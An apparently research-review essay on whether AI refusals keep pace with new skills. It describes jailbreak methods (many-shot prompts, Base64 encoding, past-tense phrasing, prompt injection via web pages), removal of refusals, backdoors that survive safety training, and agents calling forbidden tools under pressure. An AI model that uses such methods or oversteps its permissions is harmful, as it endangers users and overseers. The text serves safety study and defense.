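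If safety behavior lags behind a new skill, developers need refusal examples that involve that skill. If later training erodes safety behavior the model already had, they need to repeat their old safety tests after every later stage, including stages with harmless data, and perhaps mix some of the old refusals into the training data.

### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies follows a particular skill across checkpoints and measures both how well the model can use it and how often the model refuses harmful requests made through it. The Olmo 3 comparison comes closest, but it tracks refusal in general.

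Olmo 3 would be a good model for the missing experiment because Ettinger and colleagues released versions from each stage along with the training data. *Alignment Pretraining* has already reproduced the supervised and preference-tuning stages, so an outside group could do the same and save checkpoints more often. It could also search the published safety examples, including 2,203 among the 150,000 preference pairs, to check that none involve the skill.

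The skill could be a language with little text in the training data, or a notation invented for the experiment and taught only with harmless examples. At every checkpoint, the researchers would send the model harmful and harmless requests in plain English, then the same requests in the new language or notation. They would sort the replies into refusals, answers and unclear cases. They would also train a classifier to detect harmful requests from the model's activations on the English versions, then apply it to the activations on the other versions. This would show when the model began to recognize harm in the new language or notation, separately from how it replied.

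Observing one training run would not show whether refusals lag behind a new skill or erode after the model has learned them. Researchers would have to train several copies of the model, teaching the skill before refusals in the first, both together in the second, and refusals before the skill in the third. A fourth copy would also learn refusals first, but then get the same amount of unrelated, harmless training instead of the skill. If its refusals declined as much as the third copy's, the skill itself would not be the cause.

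| Explanation | Refusal of plain requests | Refusal through the skill |
|---|---|---|
| Lag | Stays high | Starts low, then catches up |
| Lasting gap | Stays high | Stays low |
| Erosion | Falls | Falls, or stays low |

The start of the lag window would be the hardest part to measure. If a checkpoint understands 5% of requests made through the skill, it will understand only about 25 of 500 harmful requests. With 25 requests, an estimated refusal rate of 50% would have a margin of error of roughly 20 points either way. Halving that margin would take 2,000 harmful requests. The researchers would also need to repeat each run with several random seeds, since Baherwani and colleagues found that the same skill can appear at quite different training steps in otherwise identical runs.

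Pretraining checkpoints pose a separate problem because they do not yet behave like assistants. The researchers could show each one the same few harmless exchanges before every request, but a low refusal rate would still be weak evidence of a lag. At that stage, it is more useful to measure whether the model can use the skill and whether a classifier can detect harm in requests that rely on it. The test for a lag would begin with the first checkpoint that reliably refuses harmful requests written in plain English.

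## Do larger and more capable models close the gap on their own?

Researchers have tested safety across dozens of finished models, which takes far fewer resources than following a skill through training. On average, more capable models resist a given tester better. But models of similar ability differ enormously in how well they resist, and the amount of work the developer put into safety seems to explain more of that difference than model size does. None of these studies measures the safety gap for a particular skill, so they provide only indirect evidence about the lag.

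### Resisting a weaker tester

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had one language model, the tester, try to talk another, the target, into giving harmful answers. They retrained 22 open models not to refuse the tester role, then ran more than 600 pairings with 29 targets, using 50 harmful requests and up to 25 attempts at each. They measured ability by the score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam.

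More capable testers succeeded more often, and more capable targets gave in less often. For each target, the researchers fitted

logit(success rate) = k × [logit(tester's score) − logit(target's score)] + b

where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). This produces an S-shaped curve, with success common when the tester is well ahead and rare once the target is. The value of b sets the success rate of a tester exactly as capable as the target, and k sets how quickly success changes as one pulls ahead.

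To forecast how well people will do against future models, Panfilov and colleagues assumed a human tester who scores 89.8% on the exam and used a median line with k = 1.73 and b = −0.79. Those values seem inconsistent with the ones they list for individual targets, which have medians of about 1.45 for k and 1.23 for b when the same outliers are excluded. The table shows the implied human success rate for each pair.

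| Target's exam score | With the stated line | With the medians of the listed values |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64% | 91% |
| 89.8% | 31% | 77% |
| 95% | 11% | 53% |
| 99% | 0.7% | 9% |

Both lines predict that more capable models will be harder to break, but they differ on how soon. The forecast also holds the tester fixed, whereas any newly released capable open model can serve as a new tester. If testers and targets improve equally on the logit scale, the success rate does not change.

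### The trend within one family

Much of the overall trend comes from comparing models by different developers, but the individual fits allow a rough check within a model family. The table gives the success rates these fits predict for a weak tester, Mistral-7B (30% on the exam), and a strong one, Qwen2.5-32B (60%).

| Target | Weak tester | Strong tester |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 90% | 97% |
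| Qwen2.5-72B | 50% | 93% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 36% | 74% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 33% | 77% |

The large Qwen model resisted the weak tester much better than the small Qwen model did, but it did little better against the strong tester. Between the two Llama models, a seventyfold difference in size had almost no effect. The smallest models may look safer than they are, because some of their compliant answers may be too poor to count as harmful.

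Four early Llama models, the three sizes of Llama 2 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, did not fit the trend. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 scores only about 21% on the exam, yet the strong tester's estimated success rate against it is near 11%, although the curve behind that estimate fits the data poorly. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that safety training explains the exceptions. Llama 2 was known for refusing harmless requests, and Meta seems to have trained the Llama 3 model against attacks. Later Llama models returned to the trend, so a developer can use safety training to outweigh a large difference in ability and then lose that advantage in the next release.

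These tests measure whether a model can be persuaded, but safety behavior can lag behind capabilities without any persuasion. A more capable model can become harder to persuade while also becoming able to follow requests in forms that its refusal training did not cover. For example, GPT-4 could follow requests encoded in Base64, and a user does not need to outwit the model to encode a request.

### People as testers, and newer versions

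*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a public competition that the security company Gray Swan AI and Britain's AI Security Institute ran in the spring of 2025. Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI agents to break their rules, and over 62,000 of those attempts succeeded. More capable models were somewhat less vulnerable, but the relationship was loose. Attacks succeeded at very different rates against OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, although the two models had similar abilities. GPT-4.5 was far larger than GPT-4o but not correspondingly safer.

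Attempts succeeded 5.7% of the time when people wrote to the agent directly and 27.1% when they hid instructions in material the agent would read, such as a web page. Acting on outside documents is a newer skill than chatting, so a lag would produce this kind of difference. But the two kinds of attempt covered different sets of scenarios, and an agent that obeys a hidden instruction may not have recognized that it came from an outsider.

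Newer versions are not reliably safer either. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compares three Claude models under automated attack. Single-message persuasion worked 0.7% of the time on Fable 5 and 9.5% on its successor, Fable 5.1. A method that searched through many variations worked on about a tenth of requests for both models. If Fable 5.1 is at least as capable as Fable 5, the fitted relation predicts the wrong direction for the single-message result.

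### Choosing under pressure

Agents can also do harm without anyone trying to trick them. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave agents tasks and two tools for completing them. The instructions forbade one tool and described the damage it would do. The permitted tool always returned an error, and up to twelve messages then pressed the agent to finish, for instance by citing a deadline or a plan to replace the agent. The score is the share of scenarios in which the agent called the forbidden tool at any point.

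The forbidden tool needed no inputs, so almost any agent could call it. In the earlier equation, C is close to 1 for every model, and the score depends mainly on S. This isolates a model's choices well, but it also means the benchmark cannot show when a new skill makes a model more dangerous.

The table gives results for eight of the twelve models. In the last column, the forbidden tool had a harmless-sounding name, but its function and the warnings about it were the same.

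| Model | No pressure | Under pressure | Under pressure, harmless-sounding name |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2% | 11% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4% | 12% | 47% |
| o4-mini | 8% | 16% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 46% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 12% | 55% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38% | 67% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37% | 68% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37% | 79% | 84% |

Across all twelve models, safety under pressure correlated at only about 0.10 with general quality, as measured by LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. (A caption in the paper describes the 0.10 as a correlation with *unsafe* behavior, but it is near zero either way.) Sehwag and colleagues conclude that capability is largely decoupled from safety.

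Twelve models are too few to establish that. The 95% interval around a correlation of 0.10 would run from about −0.50 to 0.64, so the true relationship could be fairly strong in either direction. The individual comparisons are more persuasive. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 both had high ratings, yet one called the forbidden tool more than six times as often as the other. The larger Llama model was safer than the smaller one, but Gemini 2.5 Pro was less safe than the lighter Flash version.

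Renaming the tool nearly quadrupled the score for o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, two of the safest models. When asked, the models said in over 99% of cases that they were not allowed to use the tool. Their good behavior under the original names evidently came partly from an alarming word. Similarly, past-tense requests seem to succeed when they lack the words that usually trigger a refusal.

### What a model could do without its refusals

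Another group of researchers asked how much harm refusals are holding back. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, work at FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety. They removed the refusals from Llama 3 models with between 1 and 405 billion parameters, and calculated

effective dangerous capability = accuracy on questions about hazardous biology × share of dangerous requests answered

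The accompanying paper, *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), reports that accuracy rose from about 55% in the smallest model to about 85% in the largest. With refusals intact, the models typically answered fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, and the product of accuracy and the share of requests answered stayed below 0.05 for every model except Llama 3.3 70B. With refusals removed, the models answered up to 95%. If both the smallest and largest models answered 95%, the product would be about 0.52 for the smallest and 0.81 for the largest.

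FAR.AI calls the difference between the two products a "safety gap". It compares a model before and after tampering, on the same plain English requests, so it doesn't measure whether safety behavior lags behind new capabilities. A model that refused every harmful request in every language and encoding could still have a large safety gap by this measure. Improving a model's refusals would widen the gap, because tampering would then change more.

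The growth of this gap with model size therefore shows how much depends on the refusals staying in place, not that refusal is falling behind. That dependence is a serious problem for models that anyone can download and retrain.

The paper also infers that refusal improves with scale, because the product for the original models stayed roughly constant while accuracy rose. This is weak evidence, since the share of dangerous requests answered would only have to fall from 5% to about 3% to keep the product constant. The five models also come from three different Llama releases, so any improvement might be due to a change in Meta's safety training.

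### A skill that weakens refusal as it grows

One older result comes closer to a lag. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil and colleagues found that a long prompt containing many examples of compliance could teach a model to comply, and that larger models learned faster from the examples. Safety training raised the number of examples needed to reach a given level of compliance but did not change the rate at which additional examples worked, so a long enough prompt could still overcome it. Learning from examples in a prompt is one of the skills that make large models useful, and here improving that skill directly weakened refusal.

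Later work has not found a general rule that larger models are easier or harder to break. Canale (2026) collected the reported trends in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*. Besides the result on long prompts, the review lists a study in which models trained with human feedback became harder to break as they grew from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters, and another that found no relation between size and how easily models broke within families from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Most such comparisons use two to five model sizes.

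*JailBound* (2026) reports a pattern like the hump. The 14B Qwen2.5, 9B Qwen3.5 and 12B Gemma models complied with harmful prompts more often than both smaller and larger models in their series. A lag could cause this, but so could chance. If each series had five sizes and their order were random, all three would peak at an intermediate size about one time in five. Results on harmless prompts of the same kind would help distinguish the two explanations.

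A strong correlation between model size and safety is still uncertain when few models are tested. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) found that larger models tended to be less vulnerable, with a rank correlation of −0.64 between size and vulnerability. With only seven models, the correlation was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). Against the trend, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters was jailbroken half as often as a Mistral model with 7 billion.

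### Size, release date and safety effort

The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Panfilov and colleagues measured resistance to persuasion, Sehwag and colleagues measured which tool an agent chose when the safe one failed, and FAR.AI measured knowledge that models normally refuse to share. The same model can resist persuasion well, choose an unsafe tool when the safe one fails, and have a great deal of the knowledge that FAR.AI measured.

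Two teams could test the same models and disagree about how unsafe they are because they used different graders. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) scored the same fine-tuned models with one grader that detects compliance and another that detects harmful content. Compliance was generally more common than harmful content, because models often gave a safe answer without refusing.

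A developer's larger models tend to be newer and to get more safety training and testing before release. Refusal could therefore rise with model size even if it depended only on the amount of safety training. Panfilov and colleagues wanted to measure a target model's defenses by the computing power used for its safety training, but developers rarely disclose that figure.

Comparing leading models released around the same time removes some of this confounding, but the differences remain large. In July 2026, FAR.AI estimated what it would cost to find a reusable method of breaking each of four models (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). The cost was $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Testers found no such method for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that one would cost more than $14,000. FAR.AI attributes the stronger results to more than a year of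 investment in layered defenses. These include filters outside the model, so the figures don't measure refusal training alone.

The direction of change also depends on the developer. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would argue for things like joining extremist groups. Recent GPT and Claude models almost never complied, but Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request without being jailbroken, and was worse than its predecessor. Model size was also a poor predictor of the language gaps in the MultiJail replication.

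### What a controlled comparison would hold fixed

Canale comes closest to separating size from effort. The study defines a burden B, the amount of training needed to bring a model of size N to a fixed safety target, and assumes that

B = a × N^α

If α is below 1, the burden grows more slowly than the model. Canale applied the same training recipe to Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. For risky attitudes the models expressed, α was 0.48, so a model 144 times as large needed only about 11 times as much corrective computing. For false answers, α was −0.05, so the burden hardly changed. The result for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, was inconclusive.

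These numbers are encouraging because the training burden grows slowly, but it still grows, and someone still has to do the training. The exponents also rose toward 1 among the larger models, so extrapolating them to even larger models would be risky.

Canale's most relevant test for a lag used a backdoor, a hidden trigger that researchers planted to make the model misbehave. Safety training removed the behavior with 128 to 256 examples when those examples included the trigger, but without it the backdoor survived at four of the five model sizes. Larger models did not reliably extend their safety training to an input it had left out. This result may not apply to encodings or languages, because a deliberately planted behavior may be harder to fix than an ordinary gap in coverage.

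A controlled test of the lag would start with base models of several sizes trained on the same text. The four K2-Horizon models that share their pretraining text would be suitable because they span a tenfold range of sizes. Researchers would give each model the same instruction tuning and refusal examples, with none of the refusal examples involving the chosen skill. They would then test every model with the same requests, number of attempts and grader, as in the proposed checkpoint experiment.

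If the larger models understood more requests made through the skill and also refused a larger share of the harmful ones they understood, size itself would be helping refusal spread. If they understood more but didn't refuse a larger share of the harmful ones, larger models would give more unsafe answers.

Researchers would also have to decide what counts as equal safety training, since the same set of examples is a smaller share of a large model's total training. They could settle this by repeating the experiment with several amounts of safety data at each model size. The results would also show whether a small model can match a large one with extra refusal examples in plain English and, if so, how many it needs.

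## Can safety training be made to arrive with the skill or before it?

Scaling alone doesn't reliably close the gap, so developers have to extend refusal to new skills themselves. In 2023, Wei and colleagues proposed a standard for this called safety-capability parity, which holds that safeguards should be as sophisticated as the model they guard.

Parity between safety and capability requires a lot of work each time a model gains a skill. If a model learns to read a new cipher, its refusals must extend to requests in that cipher. Any filter around the model and whoever grades its answers during training must also be able to read the cipher. Wei and colleagues warn that even skilled human graders may struggle with disguised text without help. The developer also has to discover the skill, preferably before users do.

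Skills also combine. When Wei and colleagues had GPT-4 look for disguises it could read, it came up with Spanish written with digits in place of some letters. Ten such skills form 45 pairs and 120 triples, so writing refusal examples for every combination soon becomes impractical. The alternative is to train refusal that generalizes without examples of each combination, so that S, the chance that a model refuses a harmful request it understands, rises along with C.

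### Safety data during pretraining

One way might be to teach safety while the model is still acquiring its skills. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, tested how early to begin. They pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens, adding safety data from the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never. Until the safety data began, the models trained only on text rated safe.

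The safety data came from harmful web pages. A language model rewrote some of them to explain why the material was dangerous and turned the worst into requests paired with refusals. In one set of runs, the researchers also scattered a warning tag through harmful text so that the models would learn to predict the tag there. All the models later got the same instruction tuning, which included refusals.

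Under ordinary use, the models that started on safety data 20% or 60% of the way through training gave the fewest unsafe answers, fewer than the model that started at the very beginning. This was true both before and after instruction tuning. The model that never got safety data was the least safe before instruction tuning, even though it had read only safe text. After further fine-tuning on arithmetic word problems, the model that started at 20% held up best.

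The result changed when the researchers used the warning tag to filter outputs. The model drafts several continuations at once and drops those in which it predicts the tag will come next. With this filtering, starting at 0% gave the safest answers. Earlier starts also made it easier for a classifier to separate safe from harmful text in the models' activations, especially in the runs with tags.

Starting the safety data early did little to reduce usefulness. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 37.2% with a start at 0%, 36.7% at 20%, 35.6% at 60% and 36.1% with no safety data. Most of the difference between starting at 0% and using no safety data came from trivia questions, where accuracy was 12.7% and 6.0% respectively, perhaps because the rewritten pages contained facts that the other model never saw. Under ordinary use, the models that started at 0% or 20% also refused slightly fewer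 harmless requests. With the tag, they refused slightly more, but their answers were more often helpful.

Models that start safety training earlier also see more safety data, so the experiment does not isolate timing. Sam and colleagues reply that more data did not consistently make the models safer. But a moderate amount could be better than a large or small one, regardless of timing. Giving every model the same number of safety examples at different times would show whether timing itself matters.

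The tests also used harmful requests in ordinary English, some with adversarial strings added. The results are therefore better evidence about whether refusals last than about whether they extend to a new skill.

*Alignment Pretraining* is more relevant to situations that refusal training has not covered. In that study, researchers added synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems to the pretraining data of 6.9-billion-parameter models, which lowered a misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened the effect but did not remove it. Anthropic's agents apparently fell back on what they had learned in pretraining when they faced unfamiliar dilemmas, so better examples in the pretraining data could improve a model's default behavior before anyone knows which new skills will need it.

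### Transferring pretraining safety to other models

Few developers can afford to pretrain a model again whenever they improve its safety data. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to copy the benefit of safety pretraining from one model to another. Their teacher was SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on safety data throughout pretraining, and their first student was SmolLM2, an ordinary model of the same size.

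The student wrote its own responses to safety prompts, and at each token, training moved its next-token probabilities toward the teacher's. Training could therefore correct mistakes that the teacher would not have made. The student also trained on ordinary instruction data to preserve its general abilities.

Both this student and one with only conventional safety training were very safe at first. After fine-tuning on arithmetic word problems, this student gave unsafe answers to 5.2% of harmful requests, compared with 14.2% for the conventionally trained one. Training a student on responses the teacher had written did not help; the rate was 15.5%. The method also worked for larger students from another family, but less well. For Llama-3-8B, it lowered the rate after fine-tuning from 16.7% to 11.9%. The student lost its advantage when at least a fifth of the fine-tuning data was harmful.

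The teacher's own rate was only 0.8%, but it scored 27.4% on general benchmarks, compared with 48.0% for the conventionally trained student. Shang and colleagues treat the lower score as a possible effect of safety pretraining. But in the earlier timing experiment, the model that never got safety data scored 21.6% on commonsense questions and 4.9% on arithmetic problems, almost the same as SafeLM's 21.1% and 5.3%. Shorter pretraining is the likelier cause, since the models in that experiment were trained on 600 billion tokens and the public SmolLM2 on about 11 trillion.

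Shang and colleagues also used the text-only teacher to train a model that can read images. After fine-tuning on science questions, the model gave unsafe responses to 8.8% of harmful image prompts, compared with 33.3% for a version with only conventional safety training. But both versions had already received safety training with images, so the method again protected existing refusals and did not have to extend them to a new skill.

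### Reasoning about written rules

Deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method for its o-series reasoning models, teaches safety after the skill, starting with a model trained to be helpful without any safety data. OpenAI puts the relevant safety rules in the prompt, has a model reason about a request and answer it, and keeps the answers that score well with a grader that can see the rules. It then deletes the rules from the prompts and trains the model on the reasoning and answers, so the model has to learn the rules. Reinforcement learning, again with a grader that can see the rules, improves how the model applies them.

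This could let refusal keep up with new skills, because a model that decodes a request while reasoning can check the result against its rules. S would then rise with C, even though no safety example used that encoding.

OpenAI reports that the method generalizes strongly to safety scenarios unlike those in training, and that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o while refusing fewer harmless requests. Encodings and rare languages would be a demanding test of that generalization, but the announcement gives no refusal rates for either. Languages may be the harder case. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not “Just Translate the Prompt”*, BlueDot interprets its results as suggesting that a model trained on safety reasoning in English may fail to reproduce it when it reasons in the language of the prompt.

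Models can also use reasoning to justify complying with harmful requests. o1 did this when requests were phrased in the past tense, as did the models that Yong and Bach tested, though a little safety data was enough to keep one of those models refusing.

In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained six models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on safety reasoning written by seven other models. The trained models learned to reason about the rules but still gave unsafe answers, and learning from a stronger model did not always make them safer. When the researchers sampled eight answers to each harmful request, many of the requests that had drawn an unsafe answer on a single try got a safe one more than half the time.

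The unsafe answers seemed to come from the student's original behavior. Pathmanathan and Huang ran each answer through the versions of the student from before and after safety training, and compared their activations at the last token. The activations were more alike on unsafe answers than on safe ones. Choosing the one of eight answers whose activations differed most between the two versions reduced the unsafe-response rate by 28 to 35%, depending on the benchmark. After reinforcement learning, the same selection method still reduced the rate by 22 to 48%, so this training had not removed the old behavior either.

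Before reinforcement learning, the selection lowered scores by about 8% on arithmetic problems and 11% on general exam questions, which is more than the "minimal" loss the paper describes.

Even so, the training made the models harder to attack. An automated attacker that revised its requests over several turns succeeded 68% of the time against an ordinary Qwen2.5-7B and 18% of the time after the safety training. For a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the success rate fell only from 88% to 68%. The students were much smaller than OpenAI's models and learned from other models' reasoning, so their failures don't show that o1 retains as much unsafe behavior. But they make it risky to assume that reasoning about rules replaces what a model learned earlier. If the old behavior remains, an unfamiliar kind of request might well bring it out, though Pathmanathan and Huang did not test encodings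 or languages separately.

In *On Deliberative Alignment*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz raises two further doubts. The first is that the jailbreaks in OpenAI's tests were designed for models that don't reason about rules, so attackers may find new ones that exploit the reasoning. The second is that the method mostly helps a model whose goals already include following the rules, while a model with other goals could use the same reasoning to pursue them more carefully. OpenAI could fairly answer that, in the evidence on encodings and languages, the more common problem is a model failing to apply a rule it has learned.

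### Tying safety to meaning

A model can connect a Swahili request with its English equivalent without writing out a translation. Yang, Liu and colleagues (*LASA*, 2026) tried to attach safety training to a point inside the model where requests with the same meaning already have similar representations.

To find it, they gave a model the same requests in several languages and examined the activations at every layer. In the early and late layers, the activations clustered by language. Near the middle, they clustered by meaning. The researchers scored both kinds of clustering and chose the layer that maximized

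score for clustering by meaning − score for clustering by language

In Llama-3.1-8B, this was layer 14 of 32. They then trained a small classifier to label that layer's activations as harmful or benign, without changing the model. Finally, they fine-tuned the model to use the classifier's output when answering. A harmful request in Swahili should produce much the same activations as its English version, so the classifier should flag it and the model should refuse.

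All the safety data was in English, Chinese and Korean. For comparison, the researchers trained the same models on the same data with KTO, the preference-tuning method LASA uses, but without the classifier. The table shows unsafe-response rates in two languages absent from the safety data.

| Model and training | Swahili, MultiJail | Bengali, MultiJail | Swahili, HarmBench | Bengali, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
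| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 56% | 27% | 86% | 52% |
| KTO alone | 57% | 11% | 73% | 28% |
| LASA | 13% | 5% | 25% | 16% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 46% | 39% | 58% | 65% |
| KTO alone | 19% | 9% | 25% | 15% |
| LASA | 8% | 5% | 16% | 17% |

In Swahili, ordinary training barely changed Qwen's behavior, while LASA prevented most of the unsafe answers. For Llama, ordinary training produced most of the improvement. Averaged over ten languages and both benchmarks, Llama's unsafe-response rate was 24.7% originally, 4.4% with KTO alone and 2.8% with LASA. Refusals also spread easily to Thai, another language without safety data, under almost every training method. Spreading them to a language that the model knows poorly seems to be harder.

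Yang and colleagues found that the classifier was more accurate in Swahili for models that did better on Swahili exam questions, though accuracy leveled off among the best models. This is close to what parity requires, since recognition of harm improves with the model's command of the language. Their curve explains 98.8% of the variation, but it has three adjustable constants and was fitted to only a few sizes of one model series.

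The calibration method of Aziz and colleagues needed a few dozen examples in each new language, while LASA needed no safety examples in the target language. But LASA depends on a prompt's meaning being available by the middle of the network. Its unsafe-response rate was 3% on emoji prompts whose meaning was fairly direct. When the model had to infer the meaning in several steps, the rate was 11%, compared with 4% for ORPO, another kind of preference tuning. A cipher that a model decodes letter by letter in its reasoning could cause the same problem, because the request would have no clear meaning when the classifier reads it.

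General performance on exams, mathematics and conversation stayed about the same or improved slightly. But few of those questions sound dangerous, so they would hardly show whether LASA makes a model refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous.

### Teaching an agent safety and skill together

Computer-use agents, which look at a screen and operate the mouse and keyboard, are a good test of whether models can learn safety along with a skill, because most models have to learn computer use in post-training. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B on 2,199 demonstrations of ordinary tasks, 460 in which the agent noticed a hazard, such as a fake website, and finished the task safely, and 81 in which it refused because the goal was harmful or there was no safe way to reach it.

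They measured skill by the share of tasks completed on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer work. They measured safety by how often the agent avoided the harmful outcome on OS-BLIND, where an innocent-looking instruction leads to harm in a particular setting. All the trained versions in the table were trained for the same number of steps.

| Training data | Tasks completed | Harm avoided |
|---|---|---|
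| None (original model) | 41.8% | 5.0% |
| Ordinary tasks | 49.0% | 6.7% |
| Ordinary tasks and hazards | 53.2% | 13.0% |
| Ordinary tasks and refusals | 48.5% | 67.7% |
| Ordinary tasks and more refusals | 43.2% | 66.7% |
| All three kinds | 49.7% | 66.3% |

Training on ordinary tasks alone improved the skill but barely changed safety, so safety began to lag behind. Adding safety examples to the same stage prevented most of that lag without making the agent less useful. Nearly all of this effect came from the 81 refusals, which made up only 3% of the demonstrations. Replacing the hazard examples with extra refusals reduced the number of tasks the agent completed and did not make it safer.

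The agent that provided the ordinary demonstrations, Qwen3.7-Plus, completed 73.3% of tasks but avoided harm only 5.0% of the time. The student, whose training also included refusals, completed 49.7% of tasks and avoided harm 66.3% of the time. A student can apparently learn a skill from an unsafe agent without becoming equally unsafe if its training includes refusals. Reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks then raised the student's completion rate to 54.2% and lowered its harm avoidance only to 64.3%.

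Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the safety measure counts an agent as avoiding harm whether it finds a safe route, refuses or fails. The stable completion rate on OSWorld makes general incompetence an unlikely explanation, but the agent may have become too quick to refuse in settings that look risky. Testing it on harmless tasks in the same settings would show whether it has.

### Limits outside the model

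Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that more safety training is the wrong remedy for agents. A harmful text is harmful because of what it says, so a model can learn to recognize it. Deleting an account may be harmful or routine, depending on what the user authorized and where the instruction came from. Li and Zhao say an action stays within bounds when

authority the action uses ⊆ authority the user granted

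They argue that the model can't reliably learn this rule because the text it reads doesn't show what authority has been granted. Training will teach it to react to suspicious wording instead.

Their evidence comes from three other studies. In one, models trained to resist instructions hidden in outside documents failed at the first step of 47 to 77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% for the untrained model. One such model also carried out 78% of a set of attacks that lacked the usual warning signs, including a request to delete an account that the untrained model had refused. Even leading models without this training kept to the authority they needed in fewer than 15% of requests. They often chose a broad tool because it required fewer inputs than a narrow one.

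Li and Zhao therefore recommend least privilege, an old principle of computer security under which a program gets only the access its task requires. The model proposes an action, and separate software checks it against the user's permissions. The software can then allow the action, narrow it or ask a person. A developer can set these limits before connecting a tool, so they can be in place before the model learns to use the tool well.

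The strongest claim, that training cannot make actions safe, goes too far. Users can state in the prompt what they authorize. In the experiments by Yu, Carroll and Bentley, models were told of a $1,000 payment limit and still exceeded it, so missing information was not the whole problem. Kang and colleagues also changed their agent's actions a great deal with 81 examples. Li and Zhao could reply that a cap in the payment system would have blocked every payment over $1,000, while Kang and colleagues' trained agent still caused harm in about a third of its tests.

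Permissions don't stop an agent from doing harm through actions it is allowed to take. A robot permitted to move things around a kitchen can put a can of compressed air on a burner, and an agent permitted to send email can send a fraudulent message. Li and Zhao also leave open how to specify permissions for open-ended tasks, how many legitimate actions the checks would block, and how permissions should pass from an agent to other agents it directs.

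Computer-use agents are harder to limit in this way because they click on a screen instead of calling a named function. The operator can restrict what the agent's account can access without having to interpret the agent's actions. Within that account, though, a monitor would have to work out from the screen whether a click will save a file or publish it. That requires some of the agent's own skill at reading screens, and the monitor has to improve as the agent does.
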